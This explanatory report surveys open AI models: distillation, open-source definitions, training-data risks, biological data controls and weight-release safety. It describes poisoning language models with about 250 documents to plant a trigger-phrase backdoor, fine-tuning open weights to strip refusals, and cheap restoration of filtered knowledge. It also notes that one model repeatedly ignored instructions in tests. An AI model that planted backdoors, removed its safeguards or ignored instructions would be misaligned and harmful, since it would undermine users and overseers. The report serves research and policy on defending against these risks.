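|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on R1's answers | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on R1's answers | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI's article examines whether distillation can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The article concludes, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models often do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and they still need reinforcement learning on tasks of their own. A leading firm can also keep its best model away from rivals.

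Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reaches a similar conclusion from an investor's perspective. It argues that distillation shortens the last and most expensive stage of building a leading model, but that Chinese companies also owe their lead in open models to strong researchers, their own pretraining and considerable computing power.

Critics see a double standard in the firms' complaints about distillation. OpenUK calls it "perhaps ironic" that American companies object to the practice when they trained on other people's text without permission. In both scraping and distillation, a developer copies text that someone else paid to produce, against the owner's stated wishes, and may use it to build a competing product. A firm that defends scraping as a form of learning can hardly argue that it is wrong in principle for others to learn from its model's answers.

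The leading firms have a stronger contract claim than most publishers, because a developer normally has to open an account and accept the terms to query a closed model at scale. But their copyright claim is weaker, because US law generally does not protect text that no human wrote.

Distillation is also aimed more directly at replacing its source than training on novels is. The court in the *Ross* case objected to copying for a highly similar purpose, and a chatbot trained on another chatbot's answers has almost the same purpose as the original, much more so than a chatbot trained on a novel. But a distiller usually pays the listed price for every answer, while the novelist received nothing.

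For newcomers, how the rules on scraping and distillation combine matters more than whether the two practices are analogous. If courts allow free scraping but enforce the ban on distillation, the leading firms can train on everyone else's content while barring others from training on their models' outputs. A newcomer can avoid the conflict by distilling an open model whose licence permits it.

### The dispute over "open source AI"

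Developers often call a model open source when they have published only its weights. In software, the term means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program, which requires the source code. The OSI adapted this idea in its 2024 Open Source AI Definition, which requires the model's weights, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must say where others can obtain the data, for free or for a fee, but they don't have to publish data they can't legally share.

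This compromise has critics on both sides. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for models published with their training data and code, like those of Ai2. On this view, a description of the data is not enough to study or reproduce a model. The argument for the OSI's version is that requiring publication of the data would exclude a hospital's model trained on patient records, and perhaps most models trained on web text, since publishing the text can infringe copyright.

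Mozilla's review of 16 releases shows that most companies don't meet even the OSI's standard. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the OSI has approved for software, but a licence gives no information about the data. OpenUK concludes that the OSI's definition "did not gain support". Nagle and Yue count any model with published weights as open, because anyone can run it for the cost of computing and so put pressure on prices.

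Nagle and Yue's broad meaning of "open" is enough for price competition. But even the OSI's definition has a weakness for data access, because a list of sources helps only developers who can still collect the text. A developer could accurately report that its text came from public websites in 2022, and a newcomer following that list in 2026 would find many of the news sites closed to crawlers. Only publishing the text itself, as Ai2 does, avoids this problem.

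### Whether open models leave power where it was

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that open models do little by themselves to spread power. People can inspect, reuse and adapt an open model, but a few large companies still hold the resources for building one from scratch, including computing power, data and the labour of labelling and grading it. The standard programming tools also came from Meta and Google.

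They add that a large company can gain from openness. Outsiders improve its model for free and build products that fit its systems, and many of them rent computers from the same few cloud companies. Calling the model "open" also helps the company lobby against regulation.

Some developments since 2024 count against this argument. Open models from companies little known outside China two years ago now compete with those of OpenAI and Google, at far lower prices. Customers who can switch to them gain power over their suppliers, even if they never train a model. Concentration has fallen if it is measured by the number of firms whose models people can choose from.

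But the argument about resources has held up well. In early 2026, the chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model pages on Hugging Face, more than any other companies. Hugging Face observed that many of these models showcased the companies' own chips. Free models help sell chips, so openness in one part of the industry can strengthen a dominant firm in another.

Nobel and colleagues offer a way to sort out this disagreement. They reject the division into open and closed models and list eight components that can each be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational control and records, applications, and the people involved. Opening one may serve one aim and harm another, so they want lawmakers to consider each component separately. They criticise a 2024 US government report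 for looking almost entirely at weights.

By this list, a typical open-weight release includes the weights and some of the code. The weights carry the effects of the training data, but the developer keeps the data itself private, along with its records of how people use its products. A company can therefore publish an excellent model and still improve its next one with conversations that competitors can't see. It has little reason to share those records, since they contain its users' private questions and are among the few things rivals can't download.

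## What does publishing training data do for safety?

Publishing a training dataset lets outsiders find illegal images, private documents and leaked test answers that its compilers missed, but it also gives that material to anyone who downloads the dataset.

Open data carries different risks from open weights. A dataset can't answer questions or write programs, so someone who wants to misuse it has to read it or train a model on it. But it can harm the people whose pictures and documents it contains even if nobody trains a model on it.

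### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about five billion image links with captions. The non-profit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl's archive and published it in 2022. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of LAION-5B.

In September 2023 a researcher who had looked at keywords in a public dataset told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that it might contain child sexual abuse material, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel's team compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so nobody had to view them. The team found 3,226 suspected cases, about one link in 1.5 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child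 Sexual Abuse*. The true number may be higher, because this method mainly detects images that child-protection groups have already recorded.

LAION withdrew the dataset that December. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with thousands of links removed (404 Media, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*).

Publishing LAION's list had spread the abuse material, because anyone could download the list and follow the links. LAION could not recall the copies people already had. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that such datasets are hard to clean because no central authority hosts the images.

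But openness also made the discovery possible. The tip came from someone who had looked at public data, and Thiel's team did not need a company's permission to check it. A firm that collected pictures from the same websites may hold the same material on private servers that outsiders cannot inspect. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) calls the case an extreme example of a wider problem, the lack of clear records of what models learn from. According to another report by Fortune (2023), the discovery also corrected anti-abuse researchers' belief that image generators could produce such material only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children.

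But the dataset had been public since 2022, and LAION had said its filters were rigorous. Publishing data allows outsiders to inspect it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The Stanford team recommends that compilers themselves check images against the databases of known abuse material. If LAION had done so, it could have caught many of these links before publishing them.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

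DataComp CommonPool, published in April 2023, is a larger successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image links and captions. Its compilers intended it for academic research and warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. By 2025 people had downloaded it and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1 percent of the dataset. Software read the text in the images and flagged possible names, identity numbers and CVs, and the researchers checked flagged images by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, US social security numbers and passports, including a child's.

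To count CVs, the team started with 3,634 images, narrowed them to 805 that looked genuine, and matched 168 to real people through LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. It estimates from this that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 CVs of people with a public presence online. Some CVs mentioned a disability or gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

The program for downloading CommonPool blurs faces by default, but the team estimates that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Users can also turn the blurring off. Because the dataset records the position of each detected face, it helps anyone who wants to collect faces.

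Removing a picture from the web only partly solves the problem. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links in the sample had stopped working, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. New users of the dataset can't get these pictures, but earlier users may still have them, and the captions remain in the list. People can ask for their entries to be removed, but only if they know they are in the dataset. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

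Privacy laws differ in how they protect personal information that is already public. The EU's data protection regulation covers it, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have published about themselves. Hong and colleagues object to that exemption, arguing that someone who posts a CV to find a job has not agreed to its use in training a model.

Private collections of web images from the same years probably contain many of the same documents. Their owners don't publish them, which spares the people affected some of the harm. But a model can still output what it has memorised, and researchers have extracted personal information from ChatGPT.

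Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs could also make developers more secretive for fear of legal trouble, since nobody can run this kind of audit on a company that publishes nothing. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written with the Open Source Initiative, proposes a middle course in which some datasets stay fully open and others are shared only under rules that protect the people and communities they came from.

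### Tracing an answer to its sources

When the full training data is public, people can look up where a model may have learned a phrase. Ai2's free tool OLMoTrace does this for its Olmo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. It finds the longest passages of the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, because common phrases reveal little.
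3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer.

For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of them for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an alphabetical index of every position in the text. In a test on 98 conversations, a search took about 4.5 seconds on average.

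If the model makes a factual claim, the user can open the matching web page and judge whether the page is reliable. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that page, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as citations. They also concede that the tool makes private or copyrighted text in the training data easier to find.

Exact matching works poorly when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, but much worse on snippets of more than 15. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that also occur in many other programs, so the true source no longer ranks first. For the same reason, OLMoTrace would probably miss the source of an article that a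 model has paraphrased.

### Leaked test questions

If the questions in a test were also in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. The developer of a closed model can check for this, but outsiders have to trust the result.

Open data let Liu and colleagues trace part of a model's answer to its training data. An Olmo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation word for word in the data used after pretraining. That step calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, a common textbook exercise, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem. Checking that would require searching for the whole question and for reworded versions of it.

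Dataset compilers can also remove suspect material and measure the difference, as the Common Pile did with its question-and-answer sets. CommonPool removed images that also appear in its evaluation tests. Because both datasets are public, other researchers can repeat these checks.

### Data poisoning

Anyone can put text on the web to try to influence the models that will learn from it, which researchers call data poisoning. One possible aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

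In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

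A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments, one on switching from English to German and one on obeying harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

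The largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones, so the number might not apply to them. The team also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the compilers' filters. If poisoned pages survived as rarely as the documents collected for Dolma 3, an attacker would have to publish about 6,500 for 250 to remain. An attacker who had read the published filtering rules might need fewer.

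Private collections of web pages are not much safer from attackers than public ones, because the leading firms' crawlers visit many of the same sites as Common Crawl's. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to find out whether their pages were included, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for those pages. Datasets of image links have a further weakness, since an image can change after the links are published. CommonPool includes a fingerprint of each image, so users can check whether they have received the original.

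Licensed archives and commissioned work are harder for outsiders to alter. But Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for fine-tuning, a danger that researchers have studied less.

The research relied on open resources. Instead of paying for more full training runs, the team continued training Pythia, a model whose developers had published its code and many intermediate versions. The team also used text from the Pile. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on a closed model.

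### What a model learns from virus data

Researchers can measure the effect of one kind of data by removing it, training the model again and comparing the results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting the structure of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them. Their performance on other proteins barely changed. The effect was greater in larger models.

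The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) counts filtering pretraining data among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models. Iraola Iribarren's *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data as a safeguard.

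However, anyone who can get the missing data can train the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families, which took only about $80 of computing even for their largest model. Some biosecurity researchers have concluded that the most hazardous data should not be freely available.

### Proposals to restrict hazardous biological data

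*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much it might help a model design a more dangerous virus.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Free to everyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
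| BDL-2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how they spread and evade immunity | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

Scientists would work with data from the top two levels in secure computing environments. They would run their programs there and take away only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way, but nobody has shown that the method works for training large AI models.

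The rules would apply only to new data, but they would cover private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would have guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a companion article in Science by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), says that open access should continue in almost all other fields.

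The main argument for acting early is that nobody can recall data once it is online. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write both papers, wants legitimate researchers to have access, but says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Developers have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so each has to guess what to leave out.

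More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in general terms. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the research organisation RAND recommended several levels of access as part of nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons.

Restricting a little data could even make it easier to publish models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights is less worrying if people can't obtain the data they would need to restore a dangerous ability.

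### Objections to restricting biological data

Data access controls could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine designers were using it, along with early laboratory studies, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. The article calls for an exception that applies without a committee's decision.

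Others doubt that the benefits of limiting openness outweigh the drawbacks. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) summarises their case. Researchers with little money depend on open tools, and the same technology can help to design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Would-be attackers also still have to make and test a pathogen in a laboratory without AI doing it for them. In one study, novices with chatbots were not significantly better at such physical tasks than novices with ordinary internet access. This suggests that misuse by amateurs is less likely, but it is weak evidence about skilled groups that already have a laboratory.

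Scientists also have career reasons to publish openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, notes that promotion committees now credit open software but seldom reward managed-access releases. The point concerns AI tools but probably applies to datasets too.

Keeping training data secret also creates a safety risk. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if they can't see the data it was trained on. The proposed board could reduce this problem by giving independent evaluators access to the data.

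The proposal may also restrict the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how a virus behaves are more hazardous than its genetic sequence alone, but they acknowledge that some models use only sequences to predict how well a virus will thrive. If sequences are enough, rules for new data will achieve little, because so many sequences are already public. Good measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread or cause disease are still scarce, so the rules could still cover much of the dangerous data if those measurements matter most.

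## What does releasing weights do for safety?

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study the model and defend themselves with it, but nobody can undo the release if the model proves dangerous. Attackers already use open models to break into computer systems, so far by exploiting familiar weaknesses. For biological weapons, the most durable safeguard yet found is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, though someone with suitable text can cheaply train that knowledge back into the model.

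### What changes when weights are public

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People can copy the files and run them on private computers, where the developer can't monitor their use or recall the copies. They can also remove safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

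Not everyone has the skill to do that, but one capable group can share its altered version with everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore want developers to judge a model by the most dangerous version others could make of it. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, jointly wrote the framework.

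Honest users also benefit from the permanence of released weights. The developer can't change or shut down a model that a hospital has downloaded. But if researchers find a fault, the developer can't repair the hospital's copy either, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

The largest open models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and an ordinary computer can't run a model nearly that large. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of such models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Hosting companies make these models easier to use by renting out access, but a host can monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed model does.

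### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing it. They found that the research of the time was not good enough to measure the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps:

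1. Specify the threat, including who would do what.
2. Assess how serious the threat is without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of what the release adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kimi K3 shows how much the effect of releasing weights on safety depends on the comparison. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. One test simulated an attacker who already has a foothold in a small company's network and wants to take over the rest. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table draws on results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

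| Compared with | What Kimi K3 added |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June 2026 | It reached step 17 on average instead of step 11, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts |
| The leading closed models with safeguards switched off | No new ability, since they reached step 28.5 on average |
| The same closed models as the public can use them | Help with attacks that their safeguards are meant to block |

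Releasing Kimi K3 would have added almost no danger if another developer had already published an equally capable model. The danger also depends on existing defences, and the test may exaggerate it because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack. The two institutes could run only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

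Judging a model by its marginal risk keeps regulators from blaming it for dangers that already exist, but every release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up to an unacceptable one. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, and Kimi K3's weights followed about six weeks later, with an average gain of six steps over GLM-5.2. Two more gains of that size would bring an open model to step 29, level with the leading closed models of July, and each developer could say that its own release had changed little.

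An absolute limit would prevent this. Tse and colleagues propose suspending any release that crosses a fixed red line and staging or restricting access to models that come close. They would also set the limits lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't tighten an open model's safeguards after release.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. Its researchers trained copies to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which used the larger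 of the two gpt-oss models.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the level the company calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had recently treated its own ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level.

The altered model did better in biology than the original, partly because it no longer refused. But it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High", on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

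The hacking results were weaker. Extra training barely improved the model, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and training on hacking exercises did not fix them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase biological risk.

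OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it tested a worst case that earlier developers had mostly ignored. Those developers usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how an altered version would behave. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same extra training. But an attacker with better training data might make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to weigh absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

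### Newer tests of hacking ability

Open models have become much better at hacking since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI found a similar result on 70 short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5.

Safeguards did little to restrict the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

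AISI also found that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the attack as GLM-5.2, but an attacker could try about 70 times with it for the cost of one attempt with Claude.

In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.AI. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

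The best open models still fall well short of the best closed ones on the hardest tasks. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading closed models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while the open model Kimi K3 did so in none.

### Attacks with cheap open models

Reports from victims show how attackers actually use models, beyond what simulated attacks show is possible. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access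 to models that run on company servers.

The software lets AI agents carry out attacks that security testers once did by hand. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC judged that the attackers are exploiting no "new or novel" weaknesses and that their software gives a typical attacker no new capability. Attacks have instead changed in speed, cost and persistence. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen, and the attacks are still easy to detect because the software generates so much conspicuous network activity.

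This is evidence of harm from open models, but it doesn't show how much of the rise they caused. The agency names open models and illegal resellers together and gives no figures for either. If open models disappeared, some attackers would pay a reseller instead, probably at a higher price and with a greater chance of losing access. The attacks can still do harm without new methods, because many organisations neglect basic security and attackers with a cheap tool to probe them all will break into more of them.

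### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers normally add safeguards after pretraining, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned that knowledge. The team came mainly from AISI and the research group EleutherAI.

They chose what they call biothreat proxy knowledge: facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to biological weapons. Their filter worked in two stages:

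1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 91 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4 percent of the main pretraining set. Filtering took little computing, because the small language model used less than 1 percent as much as training did.

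The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, with and without the filters. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on it, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the model couldn't compare the choices, the models trained on filtered text did no better than guessing.

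The filters caused no measurable loss of ability outside biology. Scores on general knowledge, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning stayed about the same. This fits Fan and colleagues' opt-out experiments, in which removing 8 percent of the tokens had almost no effect on general knowledge.

The main result is that the filtered models resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary further training on harmless text also did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the best of those later safeguards.

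O'Brien and colleagues caution that this resistance is modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06 percent of the text the models first learned from, and someone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the person already has suitable text. Creating the test and its collection of documents cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a truly dangerous collection would be even harder to assemble. The filter would therefore work best alongside the data restrictions that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

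### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. An AI agent with a search tool could find such documents by itself. The team argues that the model would add little, because a person could use the same search tool without it. That holds for looking up a single fact, but a capable model could also explain a difficult paper to a novice or combine information from several papers.

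Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, partly closed this gap. Models with both defences mostly failed to use the abstracts, but none withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Other researchers found that removing insulting and otherwise harmful text did not reliably make models behave better, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge. Hacking would also be difficult to filter out, because much of it depends on general programming skill that developers want a model to have.

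The experiment has limits. The models were weak for their size, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows facts, and making a weapon takes much more than facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biology to the training data, but this often increased the filtered models' scores on the test.

### Follow-up studies

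Later work supports the main finding but is less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. Maiwald and colleagues found that as protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. However, their virus experiments also showed that about $80 of computing could restore what filtering had removed. Larger models cost more to restore, and the restored models became slightly worse at other proteins.

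The same pattern appears in two studies of language models, in which filtering had more effect on larger models. One of them, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful documents.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, out of the training data. During pretraining, they also repeatedly trained the model to be worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at other text, though this trade-off improved with model size.

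Halving the amount of biology text, by contrast, seems to achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss to about half, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filter brought no easy gains. A model can apparently learn most of a subject from half the text, so a useful filter has to remove nearly all of that text.

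Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences available, but note that researchers still don't know which texts produce which abilities. Another method under study confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer removes that part before publishing the weights and can keep the complete version for trusted users.

### Research and defence

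Outside researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work. For instance, they have to examine a model's internal calculations to find out why it behaves as it does, and a closed model's customers cannot see those calculations. AISI says some of its own safety research depends on access to weights. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model without asking permission.

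A developer can also give vetted researchers access to the weights without publishing them. This provides much of the benefit at less risk, but the developer chooses the researchers and can exclude its critics. Access through the developer's own service is even more limited, as AISI and CAISI found with Kimi K3.

Open models also help defenders. A bank can search its own software for weaknesses without sending the code to another company, and a hospital can keep an AI system running during an attack that cuts off its internet connection. Tse and colleagues argue that open models make defenders less dependent on a few suppliers.

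Attackers can also use open models, and David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help them more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. But withholding weights would restrict defenders more than attackers. Criminals can buy stolen access to closed models, while a hospital has to do without them if it can't afford the official service or can't send its data abroad.

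### Concentration of power as a safety argument

Concentrated control of AI is a danger, as is misuse by criminals. If a few companies or governments control the most capable systems, they could use them against everyone else, or make a serious mistake that nobody outside can detect. Kapoor and colleagues list distributing decision-making power as one benefit of open models. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, open weights spread the ability to develop, test and govern AI beyond a small group of powerful countries and laboratories.

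On this view, open weights are insurance against losing access to AI. A company that controls a closed model can cut off a newspaper, a political opponent or a whole country. If a comparable open model exists, they can use that instead, and the company can't take it away.

One objection is that powerful organisations can also download open models and run far more copies of them. A government with a hundred times as many processors as a university can run a hundred times as many agents. Widder, Whittaker and West similarly argue that computing power and data remain in a few hands. The leading firms also keep their best models to themselves. Open weights therefore limit what these firms can withhold from others much more than what they can do.

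Another objection is that open models can create a new dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the spread of Chinese open models a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China. It warns that the risks are increasing as these models improve, and that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative, so it objects more to who leads in open models than to openness.

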